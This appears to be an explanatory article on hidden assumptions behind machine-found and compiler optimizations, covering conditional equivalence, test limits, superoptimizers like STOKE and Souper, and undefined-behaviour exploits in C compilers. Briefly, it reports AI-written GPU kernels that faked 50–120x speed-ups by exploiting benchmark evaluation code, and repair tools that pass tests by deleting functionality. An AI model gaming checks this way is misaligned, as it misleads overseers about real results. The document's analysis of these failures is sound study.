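# Hidden operating-condition assumptions in machine-found optimizations

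## What a hidden operating condition is

Program optimization means replacing a program or a circuit with another that does the same job using less of some resource, such as time or transistors. Engineers have long done this by hand, and compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions) do it automatically with rules that engineers wrote. A machine-found optimization comes from a search instead. A tool generates candidates by enumeration, by random mutation or with a language model, throws out those that fail a correctness check, and keeps the most efficient of the rest.

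A hidden operating condition, or hidden condition for short, is an unstated fact about the inputs, hardware, software or physical surroundings that a machine-found optimization depends on to work correctly. For example, a circuit may work only on the chip and at the temperature at which it evolved. An AI-written GPU kernel, a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor, may give the right answer only when its inputs are positive.

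### Conditional equivalence

Call the original *f*, the reference program, and its replacement *g*, the optimized version. Let *x* stand for everything on which the result may depend, which means the input data first of all, but also the processor, the library versions and, for a circuit, the temperature. Full equivalence requires *f(x)* = *g(x)* for every possible *x*. Conditional equivalence requires less:

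*f(x)* = *g(x)* for every *x* in *V*

*V* is the validity condition, the set of operating conditions under which the optimized version gives the right result. Code isn't defective just because *V* excludes some conditions. Sharma (2015), in *Conditionally correct superoptimization*, calls such code "conditionally correct" and holds that the best possible code for many applications is conditionally correct.

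Whether it causes trouble depends on two other sets. *T* is the set of conditions under which somebody checked the candidate, and *D* is the set of conditions the program meets in use. The bad case is when *D* contains a point outside *V*, so the optimization breaks, and *T* lies inside *V*, so the tests don't reveal the problem.

A precondition is a validity condition written as a logical statement that a person or a tool can check. *Automatic Synthesis of Weakest Preconditions for Compiler Optimizations* (Lopes, 2014) defines it as a sufficient condition for applying an optimization safely. The weakest precondition is also necessary, so it describes *V* exactly. A narrower condition is safe but misses opportunities to optimize, and one that reaches beyond *V* produces wrong programs. Lopes reports that LLVM, a widely used compiler, generated wrong code for some integer comparisons because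 a developer had got the precondition of one rewrite wrong. The developer who fixed it commented that the right constraints "may not be obvious" and used an automatic theorem prover to confirm them. He found no simple condition for a related operation and left that optimization switched off.

### An example in eight bits

In this example, integers are signed and have eight bits, so they run from −128 to 127. Arithmetic wraps, so adding 1 to 127 gives −128. The reference program computes (*x*\*2)/2. The optimized version returns *x*, which saves a multiplication and a division.

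At *x* = 100, doubling gives 200, which does not fit and wraps to 200 − 256 = −56. Halving that gives −28, whereas the replacement returns 100.

| *x* | Reference: (*x*\*2)/2 | Optimized: *x* | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 63 | 63 | 63 | yes |
| 64 | −64 | 64 | no |
| 100 | −28 | 100 | no |
| −64 | −64 | −64 | yes |
| −65 | 63 | −65 | no |

The doubling stays in range exactly when *x* lies between −64 and 63, so *V* contains 128 of the 256 possible inputs. A test set of the numbers from 1 to 50 lies entirely inside *V*, so the replacement passes every test. Whether it fails in use depends on *D*. It will probably never fail in a program that handles outdoor temperatures in degrees Celsius, but it will fail constantly in one that processes loud audio samples.

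People misjudge this condition too. On the mailing list for the GCC compiler (2005), a programmer objected to the same rewrite for ordinary C integers, calling it invalid unless *x* was known to lie between 0 and the largest integer. Scaled down to eight bits, his condition includes 64 to 127, where the rewrite fails under wrapping, and excludes −64 to −1, where it works. The reply, in the thread *Where does the C standard describe overflow of signedintegers?* (2005), was that the rewrite is valid as it stands, because an optimizer may change what undefined code does. The C standard sets no requirements for undefined behaviour, which includes signed overflow. On that reading, inputs outside *V* do not count against the optimization, because the reference program has no right answer for them.

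Compilers can't assume that unsigned arithmetic never overflows, because C defines unsigned overflow as wrapping. lichtung's *Why signed (x\*2)/2 folds to x but unsigned doesn't* compares the two cases on version 21 of Clang, LLVM's C compiler. Clang reduces (*x*\*2)/2 − *x* to zero for signed integers but still generates code to compute it for unsigned ones. The compiler records the assumption internally as a flag on the signed multiplication, "nsw" for "no signed wrap", so the condition is written down, but where the programmer is unlikely to look.

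### What a passing check establishes

A correctness check decides whether a search accepts a candidate. There are four kinds:

- A test runs both versions on chosen inputs and compares the outputs, as *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written GPU kernels, does with five random inputs per problem.
- A proof covers every input at once: the tool in *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (2015) either proves a compiler rewrite correct or produces a counterexample, and with it the researchers found eight wrong rewrites among more than 300 from LLVM.
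- A language rule permits a rewrite without any look at particular inputs, which is how compilers come to turn X\*2/2 into X, as Chris Lattner explains in the LLVM Project Blog's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011).
- A physical measurement puts the candidate into real hardware and records what the hardware does, and some searches for circuits rely on it.

Tests are the common choice, and simple arithmetic limits what they can establish. Suppose *g* fails on a fraction *q* of the conditions from which the tester draws. The chance that *n* independent draws all pass is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the *q* at which that chance drops to 5%:

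*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 5 this comes to about 45%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 passes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Safety engineers use the same formula with stricter requirements. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a reactor protection system that had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. That takes 4,603 runs without a failure.

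A kernel can thus pass five tests and still be wrong nearly half the time, though most faulty kernels are probably not like that. *MultiKernelBench* (2025), which also uses five random inputs, found on two other hardware platforms that five tests generally gave the same result as 100, probably because a faulty kernel tends to fail on almost every draw or almost none. But both this finding and the bound apply only to inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. In the eight-bit example, five draws from all 256 values have a 1 in 32 chance of missing the fault, while even a million draws from the numbers 1 to 50 would always miss it.

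Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how the bound changes when the mix of demands in use differs from the mix in testing. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If use has the same mix, the 95% confidence bound on the probability of failure per demand is 0.1%. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, the bound rises to 4%, even though the software hasn't changed. A class with no tests is worse still, because nothing rules out the system failing every time that class occurs, and the same is true of any condition in *D* that *T* leaves out.

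The formula also assumes a single candidate, which matters more for searches than for reactors. If 1,000 candidates each fail on 45% of inputs and each gets five random tests, about 50 will pass all five. Littlewood and Wright similarly point out that a system given a fresh test after every failure will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate.

### Why a search tends to find such conditions

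Programs that are correct only on *T* turn up partly by luck and partly because the search favors them. The search looks for the fastest program that agrees with *f* on *T*. The candidates include every program fully equivalent to *f*, plus all those that agree on *T* and go wrong elsewhere. The fastest candidate is therefore at least as fast as the fastest fully equivalent program, and it is strictly faster whenever handling the inputs outside *T* correctly takes extra time. Removing an instruction that matters only outside *T* speeds up the program without lowering its test score. With tests from 1 to 50, the multiplication and the division in the eight-bit example are instructions of this kind.

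The argument gives a direction but no rate, and the rates vary widely. In automatic program repair, where a tool searches for a patch that makes failing tests pass, *Astor* (2018) cites an analysis of three search-based tools in which the vast majority of patches worked simply by deleting functionality. *SysLLMatic* (2025) describes a language-model optimizer whose developers read through everything that had passed the automated tests. Among 145 small programs, they found one whose core function had disappeared. Much of the gap may exist because a language model, unlike a random mutator, starts from code that resembles what people write. The tools also had different goals, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

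### What does not count as a hidden condition

Specialization is the deliberate use of a known and stated restriction to make a program faster. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write separate SAT solvers for 189 families of logic formulas. A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Including the time to verify answers, the specialists ran about five times faster on average than the best general-purpose solver for the family. Their restrictions are severe but explicit. In the survey, 97.2% of the 567 specialists check that a formula has the expected structure, and most of them quickly answer "unknown" to formulas from other families. An independent checker then verifies each answer.

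The same line of code can be legitimate in one context and contain a hidden operating condition in another. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 453 fast AI-written kernels in which two automated judges agreed that six were suspicious. Manual review found two of the six legitimate because their loop bounds were fixed numbers that fitted the prescribed dimensions of the input arrays. This is standard practice as long as whoever uses the kernel knows those dimensions. If someone copies the kernel into another program without that information, the fixed bound becomes a hidden condition.

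An ordinary bug is harder to separate from a hidden operating condition, because it too can leave *f* and *g* in agreement on *T* and nowhere else. It helps to ask whether the gain depends on the fault. When Green and colleagues ran each specialist on the other families, the checker rightly rejected the answers in one pairing of solver and family. That solver lost a minus sign if the sign fell exactly on the boundary of a 64-kilobyte buffer. This is a bug, because reading the sign properly would sacrifice almost none of the gain, whereas restoring the multiplication in the eight-bit example would eliminate all of it. Many cases lie in between. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) lists both off-by-one errors and assumptions about block size as faults in kernels that pass at the tested shape and fail elsewhere.

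Other reported speed-ups never existed under any condition, because the measuring code was at fault. *LARK* (2026) cites kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times by exploiting the evaluation code. Faulty measurement can also make a real result look false. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), a home-made timing loop idled between trials, so the graphics processor lowered its clock speed, and the researchers retracted a real result.

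### Validity and benefit

An optimized version can be correct under all operating conditions but better than the original under only some of them. The benefit condition is the set of operating conditions under which it is also faster, smaller or otherwise better. Lopes describes a compiler design that first verifies the precondition and only then estimates whether the change is beneficial. In one of his examples, the optimized code computes a value once, before a branch, where the original computed it twice. The precondition guarantees the same result, but the processor must hold the value in a register for longer, so computing it twice may be faster if registers are scarce.

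Benefit conditions can be as hidden as validity conditions, and a correctness check will not reveal them, since both versions return the same answers whether or not the conditions hold. Some concern the hardware. KernelBench notes that FlashAttention-2, a hand-optimized kernel for language models, loses 47% in hardware utilization when moved from Nvidia's A100 processor to its successor, the H100. Others concern the input. One of the SAT specialists scored about 10,000 times worse than the general-purpose solver on held-out formulas, because one of them had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. The agent had seen no such formula in that family. With that formula excluded, the specialist scored 14 times better than the general-purpose solver.

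*Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) measured how much faster programs run when compiled at optimization level O3 instead of the next level down, O2. For the benchmark program perlbench, O3's speedup over O2 ranged from 0.92 (a slowdown) to 1.10, depending only on the order in which the linker joined the compiled files. Changing the size of an environment variable that the program never used moved the speedup between 0.91 and 1.07. Both changes shift code or data in memory, which alters its alignment in the processor's internal buffers. Perlbench was among the more sensitive programs, but on one of the test machines the file order determined whether O3 helped or hurt for five of the 12 programs. Averaged over 484 combinations of file order and variable size, the gain for perlbench was 0.7%.

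## Superoptimizers: search followed by an equivalence check

A superoptimizer searches instruction sequences for a more efficient equivalent of a given one. The engineers who write a compiler's rules have at least considered when each rule is valid, but a superoptimizer finds its own rewrites. It can be hard to tell from the result why a rewrite works, and even harder to tell under what conditions it works.

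A typical modern superoptimizer repeats four steps:

1. Take a short fragment of the reference program and note which values it reads and which of its results later code needs.
2. Generate a cheaper candidate.
3. Run the candidate on a few test inputs and discard it if any output differs.
4. Send the survivors to a solver, a program that settles logical formulas. If the solver proves that no input separates the two versions, accept the candidate. If it finds such an input, add this counterexample to the tests and go on searching.

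The loop is the same however the tool generates candidates. Superoptimizers for neural networks also use it, but on graphs of array operations instead of instruction sequences.

Superoptimizers run tests before calling the solver because tests are much faster. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) measured well under 100 solver checks per second for the superoptimizer STOKE, compared with nearly 500,000 test runs.

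In the notation of the previous section, the solver looks for an *x* with *f(x)* ≠ *g(x)*. But *x* contains only what somebody has modeled, usually the registers and sometimes the memory. A proof can therefore leave conditions hidden too, though different ones from those that tests miss.

### Massalin's superoptimizer

The original superoptimizer ended up relying on tests alone. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a tool that took a short machine-language program for the Motorola 68020 processor and tried every sequence of one instruction from a chosen set, then every sequence of two, and so on until one matched. Its first example is a function that returns 1, 0 or −1 for the sign of a number *x*. The C compiler produced nine instructions and clever programmers managed six. The search found four, which use the carry flag, a bit that the processor sets when an addition or subtraction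 runs over the end of a register:

| Instruction | *x* = 5 | *x* = 0 | *x* = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double d0, which holds *x* | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| Subtract d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| Replace d0 with 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 |
| Add d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

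The code leaves the answer in register d1 and overwrites *x* in d0, so it is a safe replacement only where nothing later reads *x* from d0.

An early version of the tool compared programs as Boolean formulas, which proves whether they are equivalent. It tested about 40 programs per second and could handle programs of three instructions in reasonable time. Running the candidates on hand-picked inputs instead raised the rate to 50,000 per second, and the tool could then handle programs of 12 instructions in several hours. Massalin then dropped the Boolean comparison, inspected the results by hand, and had "yet to find an incorrect program".

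That is encouraging, but Massalin doesn't say how many programs were inspected. Massalin also found that a program is very unlikely to pass the tests and fail the Boolean comparison. But the tool tried 180 million programs an hour at full speed and stopped at the first match, so it may still return a wrong program that passes the tests.

John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, wrote in a 2013 blog post that this superoptimizer was "perfectly capable of emitting incorrect code". This could have happened with the sign function, whose test inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every integer from −1024 to 1024. All of these fit into 16 bits, so a candidate that computed the sign from only the lower 16 bits of *x* would pass every test and then get about half of all 32-bit inputs wrong. Anyone reading a four-instruction program would probably notice the mistake, but it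 would be much easier to miss among 40 instructions.

### STOKE

STOKE put a solver back behind the tests and replaced enumeration with random search. At each step it changes the current program at random, for instance by swapping two instructions or replacing an operand. It then computes a cost, which adds the number of wrong output bits on the tests (32 of them by default) to an estimate of the running time. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the cost. If the change raises the cost by Δ, STOKE keeps it with probability

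e^(−βΔ)

With the published setting of β = 0.1, the search accepts 37% of changes that add 10 to the cost. Temporarily accepting broken programs helps it escape dead ends. To reach entirely different algorithms, Schkufza and colleagues also started some searches from random code and ignored speed until the code was correct. STOKE's version of a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of the GCC compiler with full optimizations. STOKE found a new algorithm for seven of its 28 benchmarks.

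The rate at which candidates pass the tests and then fail the proof would show how many hidden conditions the tests alone would have let through. Schkufza and colleagues write only that the number of failed validations needed to arrive at a robust set of tests is "quite low", and neither they nor Massalin gives a figure.

The README for StanfordPL's *STOKE*, the code that the Stanford group later released, documents a case of this. The example function counts the 1 bits in a 64-bit integer *x*. The processor has an instruction for this, popcntq, and a variant, popcntl, that reads only the lower half of the register. When the test inputs are all small, STOKE sometimes returns popcntl, which is correct only when *x* < 2³². Since popcntq is also a single instruction, the substitution saves little or nothing, and STOKE probably picks it by chance.

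The README's remedy is to include some test inputs that use more than 32 bits. Its example program doesn't produce any, because it counts the bits of consecutive integers from zero and the suggested settings stop it at 10 million, which fits into 24 bits. The tutorial holds back 1,016 of its 1,024 tests for a final check, but if all the tests were recorded from that program, the held-back tests can't detect errors that occur only on wider inputs, and neither can the eight that guide the search.

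Switching to the solver doesn't guarantee that every input is checked. For code with loops, STOKE's bounded validator follows each path only up to a set number of repetitions. In the bit-counting example, a bound of 8 roughly means that the proof covers 8-bit inputs, so popcntl would pass. A bound of 64 covers every input, but the running time grows exponentially with the bound, and the default is 2. Regehr's statement that STOKE would never give the user wrong code, because a symbolic check comes last, describes the loop-free procedure in the original paper. The tutorial for the released tool uses held-out tests as the final check, and users have to ask for the solver.

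### Souper and path conditions

A compiler can often infer facts about a code fragment from the code around it. For example, inside a block that begins with "if *x* < *y*", *x* is less than *y* whenever the code runs. *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) presents Souper, which collects such facts, called path conditions, from LLVM's internal representation of a program. Given a path condition *P*, the solver looks for an input *x* that satisfies *P* but gives *f(x)* ≠ *g(x)*. If there is none, the rewrite is valid with *P* as a precondition.

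In the paper's example, the reference program computes whether *a* equals *x* and differs from *y*. On its own, Souper can't improve it. Given the path condition *x* < *y*, it drops the second comparison and computes only whether *a* equals *x*, because an *a* that equals *x* must then be less than *y*. Reusing the shorter version elsewhere can go wrong:

| *a* | *x* | *y* | *x* < *y*? | Reference | Optimized |
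|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | yes | true | true |
| 7 | 5 | 9 | yes | false | false |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | no | true | true |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | no | false | true |

The rewrite fails only when *a*, *x* and *y* are all equal. It is therefore correct for every *a* as long as *x* ≠ *y*, so the path condition is safe but stricter than necessary.

If *x* and *y* mark the start and end of a buffer and *a* is the current position, the expression is true when the program is at the start with something left to read. If someone copies the optimized version to a place where the buffer may be empty, the program will try to read data that isn't there whenever the buffer is empty. Empty buffers are common, but random tests will almost certainly miss this case because three random 64-bit numbers coincide with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

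Souper avoids this mistake because it stores the path condition as part of the pattern that the rewrite replaces. The risk arises when people port a rewrite by hand, as developers of LLVM and Microsoft's C++ compiler have done with Souper's suggestions. They then need a precondition that suits the new setting, which tools such as Alive-Infer are designed to infer (Menendez and Nagarakatte, 2016, *Precondition Inference for Peephole Optimizations in LLVM*).

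Path conditions also stop applying when branches rejoin. One of Souper's test functions adds 3, 2, 1 or 0 to *a* when the remainder of *a* divided by 4 is 0, 1, 2 or 3, respectively. It then returns the last two bits of the sum, which always equal 3. Proving this requires matching each remainder to its branch after all four have merged, so Souper keeps a second kind of record that ties each fact to the branch it came from.

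Souper also uses the solver to generate candidates. The solver finds a way to connect instructions that gives the right answer on one input, then checks whether the result is right on all inputs. If it isn't, Souper rules out that arrangement. It starts with candidates that need no new instructions, then adds one instruction at a time. While compiling LLVM, Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. Nobody will read the conditions of that many rewrites, so it matters that a machine records them.

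### Kernels that are right only for some inputs

Path conditions capture only what the surrounding code guarantees. Programmers often know more, such as that an array's length is always a multiple of four or that two arrays never overlap. A compiler without this knowledge has to generate code for cases that never occur. Sharma, Schkufza, Churchill and Aiken exploit this difference in knowledge in *Conditionally correct superoptimization*.

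A loop that adds up *n* integers one at a time can be made faster by using vector instructions to add four per round into four partial sums, stopping once it has reached or passed *n*. This version takes three rounds for both *n* = 12 and *n* = 10. The total is right for 12, but for 10 the last round includes two values from beyond the end of the array. Handling the leftover elements properly takes extra instructions, which account for a larger share of the running time on short arrays.

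Tests can't prove the two loops equal for every *n*, and neither can a solver that unrolls them a fixed number of times. Induction can:

- Before the loops start, both totals are zero.
- If the totals agree after *k* rounds of the fast loop and 4*k* rounds of the slow one, they still agree after the next round, because both add the same four numbers and the order doesn't matter for wrapping integers.
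- The loops therefore give the same result if they stop at the same element, which they do when *n* is a multiple of 4.

The last step produces the precondition, which is harder to find in general. The two loops also agree when the arrays are empty, but that condition is useless. Sharma names two main difficulties: finding conditions that are non-trivial and useful, and proving equivalence under them when the code has loops.

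The method combines three techniques. Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of values, such as "a multiple of 4", to derive facts that hold on every run. Decision procedures, the algorithms inside solvers, determine whether a formula is always true. Testing runs the program on specific inputs. In the summing example, tests that passed at 8 and 12 and failed at 10 and 13 would suggest the condition, and the induction would confirm it. The resulting x86 superoptimizer produced programs that were often multiple times faster than those from production compilers.

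The person who ran the tool knows the condition, but the optimized kernel can end up in a program whose author doesn't. Unless a guard checks the condition at run time, the kernel may then run when it doesn't hold.

In *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client*, Churchill, Sharma and colleagues (2017) optimized 13 routines from the standard C library for Native Client, a sandbox in the Chrome browser. They used a bounded check only to steer the search toward promising code, and a separate verifier that covers any number of repetitions made the final decision. This avoids the popcntl problem because the verifier rejects any candidate that is right only up to the bound, even if that candidate misled the search.

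### Assumptions that survive a proof

Memory is the hardest part of the machine to model. A program that writes 1 through pointer *p*, writes 2 through pointer *q* and then reads through *p* gets 1, unless the pointers alias (refer to the same location), in which case it gets 2. Massalin tested code with pointers and found the results inconclusive. Souper doesn't model memory, so it stops its analysis wherever a value is loaded from memory. STOKE's original validator compared addresses, but to keep the running time manageable it assumed that code accesses the stack, which holds a function's local data, only at constant distances from the stack pointer. According to StanfordPL, the released version fully supports memory, even with complex aliasing.

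Even a complete model of memory usually assumes that nothing else accesses it. Regehr advised someone writing a home-made operating system against using STOKE, because it did not preserve accesses to shared memory or device registers. Reading a device register twice may return two different values or trigger two actions, so merging the reads changes what the program does. He thought this would not be very hard to fix. A commenter on the same post raised a worse possibility, that a previously harmless bug elsewhere may cause problems if it makes the program read memory that the optimized code uses differently.

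The proof also covers only the outputs on the list. For the bit-counting function, the user tells STOKE that later code needs the register rax, and the optimized version may leave any value in other registers that the calling convention doesn't protect. If the list omits a register that later code reads, the solver's proof will still be valid, but it won't guarantee that the register holds the right value.

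An equivalence check requires a rule for undefined operations. Schkufza and colleagues leave open what equality means for programs with undefined behaviour. They also don't require a rewrite to preserve hardware exceptions, although they consider that an easy extension. Souper, by Sasnauskas and colleagues, has the solver assume that division by zero never happens. For both addition and multiplication, Souper has separate instructions for operations that may wrap and operations that must not. The eight-bit rewrite from the previous section therefore passes or fails depending on which multiplication instruction the fragment contains.

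Some simplifications only make a validator miss correct optimizations. STOKE's original validator treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that returns equal results for equal inputs. Anything proved for every such function also holds for real multiplication, so the proof is still valid, but the validator will reject correct rewrites that depend on other properties of multiplication.

Floating-point code raises a different problem, because rounding makes exact equality too strict a test for many useful rewrites. In another post, which sketches a design for an LLVM superoptimizer, Regehr listed floating-point code and loops as the more challenging cases. Souper does not handle floating point. STOKE can trade accuracy for speed by accepting results that differ slightly from the reference. It can measure this error in units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighboring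 floating-point numbers.

A rewrite may stay within the tolerance on one range of inputs and exceed it on another. Suppose the reference program computes (*a* + *b*) − *a* and the optimized version returns *b*. The two agree for *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, but for *a* = 10¹⁶ and *b* = 1, standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the sum back to 10¹⁶, so the reference returns 0 and the optimized version returns 1. Numerical programmers sometimes write such expressions on purpose to recover the rounding error, which the rewrite would prevent.

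A proof of equivalence doesn't cover the benefit condition either. During the search, STOKE estimates speed by adding up the average delay of each instruction. This estimate is inaccurate for code whose instructions can run in parallel, so STOKE times the best candidates on real hardware before choosing one. The choice of inputs also matters for programs whose speed depends on their data. Another commenter on Regehr's post pointed out that if a sorting routine were timed on nearly sorted data, a search might well choose bubble sort, which is very slow on disordered data. Regehr agreed that there may be no good way to deal with that case.

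Souper's optimizations also had a benefit condition. They made the Clang compiler 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, even though Souper had only replaced variables with constants. The same kind of change had made Clang faster with earlier versions of LLVM, and Sasnauskas and colleagues did not yet know why the effect on speed had changed.

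## Compilers that rely on undefined behaviour

An ordinary compiler, unlike a superoptimizer, applies rules that people wrote. Most of those rules are right, and the wrong ones that Alive found in LLVM are compiler bugs. But the compiler itself finds the conditions its optimizations depend on, by working out what must be true at each point in a program if the program never triggers undefined behaviour. The C standard states the general assumption that programs avoid undefined behaviour, but nobody writes down what it implies for a particular program, and the programmer may learn of these implications only when the program breaks.

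The designers of C left some cases undefined because they wanted an extremely efficient language, according to the LLVM Project Blog, whereas Java's designers gave up some speed to get the same behaviour everywhere. Processors handle many of these cases differently. Shifting a 32-bit 1 left by 32 places gives 1 on x86 processors and 0 on PowerPC, so any fixed answer would require extra instructions on one of them.

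Compilers also use this freedom to delete code. *Undefined Behavior* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes a patch to Linux's ext4 file system. The kernel shifted 1 left by an amount read from the disk and later divided by the result, so a doctored disk could cause a division by zero. A developer added a check that the result was not zero. Clang assumes that the shift amount is in range, and within that range the result is never zero, so Clang deleted the check and left the kernel vulnerable.

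### A deleted null check

In 2009, the Linux driver tun, which provides virtual network devices, contained a function that did three things in this order:

1. It obtained a pointer, also called tun.
2. It read a field of the structure at that address.
3. It returned an error if the pointer was null, meaning that there was no structure.

The last two steps are in the wrong order, but on its own this was a mild mistake. A null pointer holds address 0, which is normally unreadable, so step 2 would have made the kernel report a fault and stop the process. If an attacker had made address 0 readable, step 3 would still have caught the null pointer.

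GCC removed the kernel function's null check because the function had already read through the pointer. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so after the read the compiler may assume that the pointer is not null and that the check is redundant. An attacker who mapped memory at address 0 could then get the kernel to run the rest of the function and gain extra privileges.

A test with a null pointer would not have revealed the change, because both versions fail at step 2 unless address 0 is readable. Ordinary use would almost never combine a null pointer with a readable address 0. But an attacker deliberately chooses operating conditions outside *V*, so a low failure rate in random testing offers little protection.

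### Multiplying 60,000 by 60,000

In *undefined behavior*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Wang presents a function from a processor emulator. It multiplies two unsigned 16-bit integers, stores the product as an unsigned 32-bit integer and returns it as an unsigned 64-bit one. The result can be undefined even though every type in the source is unsigned and unsigned arithmetic wraps by definition, because C converts 16-bit operands to its standard integer type before multiplying. That type is signed and usually has 32 bits, so its largest value is usually 2,147,483,647. Multiplying 60,000 by 60,000 gives 3,600,000,000, which exceeds that limit, and the result of signed overflow is undefined.

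The processor still produces 32 bits, and the answer depends on how the compiler widens them to 64:

| Step | 300 × 300 | 60,000 × 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True product | 90,000 | 3,600,000,000 |
| Its 32 bits, read as a signed integer | 90,000 | −694,967,296 |
| Widened by adding zeros | 90,000 | 3,600,000,000 |
| Widened by copying the sign bit | 90,000 | 18,446,744,073,014,584,320 |

The compiler would have to add zeros if overflow were possible. Without overflow, the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative, so both methods give the same result and the compiler may use either. GCC has produced both answers for this function.

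The product overflows for about 15% of all pairs of 16-bit inputs, so random tests over the full range would soon expose a compiler that copies the sign bit. Tests limited to inputs up to 46,340 would miss it because their products don't overflow. Even tests over the full range would miss the problem if the compiler used for testing adds zeros, and the next version may not add them. The compiler version is therefore one of the operating conditions. Converting one operand to an unsigned 32-bit integer before multiplying fixes the problem.

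### How common the practice is

Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2015), in *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, tried six safety checks on 12 C and C++ compilers. One was `x + 100 < x`, which programmers write to detect overflow but which is always false if signed integers never overflow. The paper shows results for five of the checks, and every compiler deleted at least one of these. GCC's 1992 version deleted none of the five, while its 2014 version deleted four. A program can therefore break when it is recompiled with a newer compiler, even if its code hasn't changed for years.

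Turning optimization down is an unreliable defense, since some compilers deleted checks even at level O0, which is supposed to switch optimization off.

The damage can also spread beyond the undefined operation. FreeBSD's C library computed a seed for random numbers from the time, the process number and a variable that the programmer had deliberately left uninitialized, hoping for extra randomness. Because reading such a variable is undefined behaviour, Clang gave the whole expression an arbitrary value and dropped even the time and the process number.

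### The STACK checker

Wang and colleagues call code unstable if a compiler can remove or simplify it only by assuming that undefined behaviour never occurs. Their checker, STACK, looks for such code in four steps:

1. Translate the program into LLVM's internal representation and attach to each risky operation the condition that makes it undefined, such as a zero divisor.
2. Optimize the program without the assumption, as if integers and pointers wrapped and a null pointer were simply address 0. Code that disappears here is ordinary dead code, and STACK does not report it.
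3. Optimize again, this time assuming that none of the attached conditions ever holds.
4. Report any code that only the second run removed or simplified, and name the undefined operations responsible.

A solver makes the decisions in both runs. Let *R*ₑ(*x*) mean that input *x* makes the program reach a piece of code *e*, and let *U*ₑ(*x*) mean that *e* is undefined for that input. The assumption in the second run is that, for every *e* in the program,

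*R*ₑ(*x*) implies not *U*ₑ(*x*)

The tun function returns an error when tun = 0. In the first run, the solver searches for an input with tun = 0 and finds one, so the return stays. The second run adds the condition tun ≠ 0, because the function always reads through the pointer before it reaches the return. No input satisfies both conditions, so the return can be removed, and STACK reports it. For comparisons such as x + 100 < x, STACK tries "true" and then "false" as replacements and uses the solver to check whether any input makes the comparison differ from its replacement.

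Working out the assumption for an entire large program is infeasible, so STACK analyzes one function at a time and considers only the operations that run on every path to the code. It may miss unstable code as a result, but a compiler could legally remove anything it reports.

Between July 2012 and March 2013, the researchers ran STACK on operating system kernels, virtual machines, databases, video software, language runtimes and security libraries. Developers confirmed and fixed 161 new bugs (160 in an earlier count). In the Debian Linux archive, STACK reported unstable code in 3,471 (40%) of the 8,575 packages that contained C or C++. Nobody checked these warnings one by one, so 40% is not the share of packages with a harmful bug.

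The researchers did check every warning for two programs. In Kerberos, an authentication system, the developers confirmed and fixed all 11, one of which an attacker could exploit remotely. The 68 warnings for the Postgres database were more varied:

| Postgres warnings | Number |
|---|---|
| Fixed after the researchers showed how to crash the server | 9 |
| Checks that Intel's or PathScale's compiler already deleted | 29 |
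| "Time bombs" that no surveyed compiler deleted yet | 26 |
| Redundant checks that a compiler can safely delete | 4 |

Only the last group counts as false alarms, which gives a rate of 4 out of 68, or 6%. A developer who cares only about today's compilers would also count the time bombs, which raises the rate to 44%. The lower figure is fairer for a program that people will compile for decades, but the Postgres developers were hesitant to fix even the 29 checks that existing compilers deleted.

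One of the Postgres bugs also depended on the processor. Dividing −2⁶³ by −1 gives 2⁶³, which doesn't fit into a signed 64-bit integer. Postgres divided first and checked for overflow afterwards. In 2006 its developers had tried this case and concluded that it "seemed OK", probably because they tested on a 32-bit x86 processor, where a library function does the division and returns −2⁶³. On 64-bit x86, the processor's division instruction raises an exception, so a single database query could crash the server. The developers' fix used a different overflow check, which STACK also flagged and which is one of the time bombs.

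STACK's miss rate is harder to establish. It found seven of ten examples of unstable code from real systems. It missed two because the researchers had left out the relevant kinds of undefined behaviour, for which GCC already gives warnings, and one because it analyzes functions separately as a shortcut. Other researchers had collected the examples because they were striking, so the sample probably doesn't represent unstable code in general.

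### Flags that define the behaviour

GCC and Clang have flags that replace some undefined behaviour with a fixed rule:

| Flag | What the compiler must allow for |
|---|---|
| -fwrapv | Signed integers may wrap on overflow |
| -fno-delete-null-pointer-checks | A pointer may be null even after the program has read through it |
| -fno-strict-aliasing | Pointers to different types may refer to the same memory |

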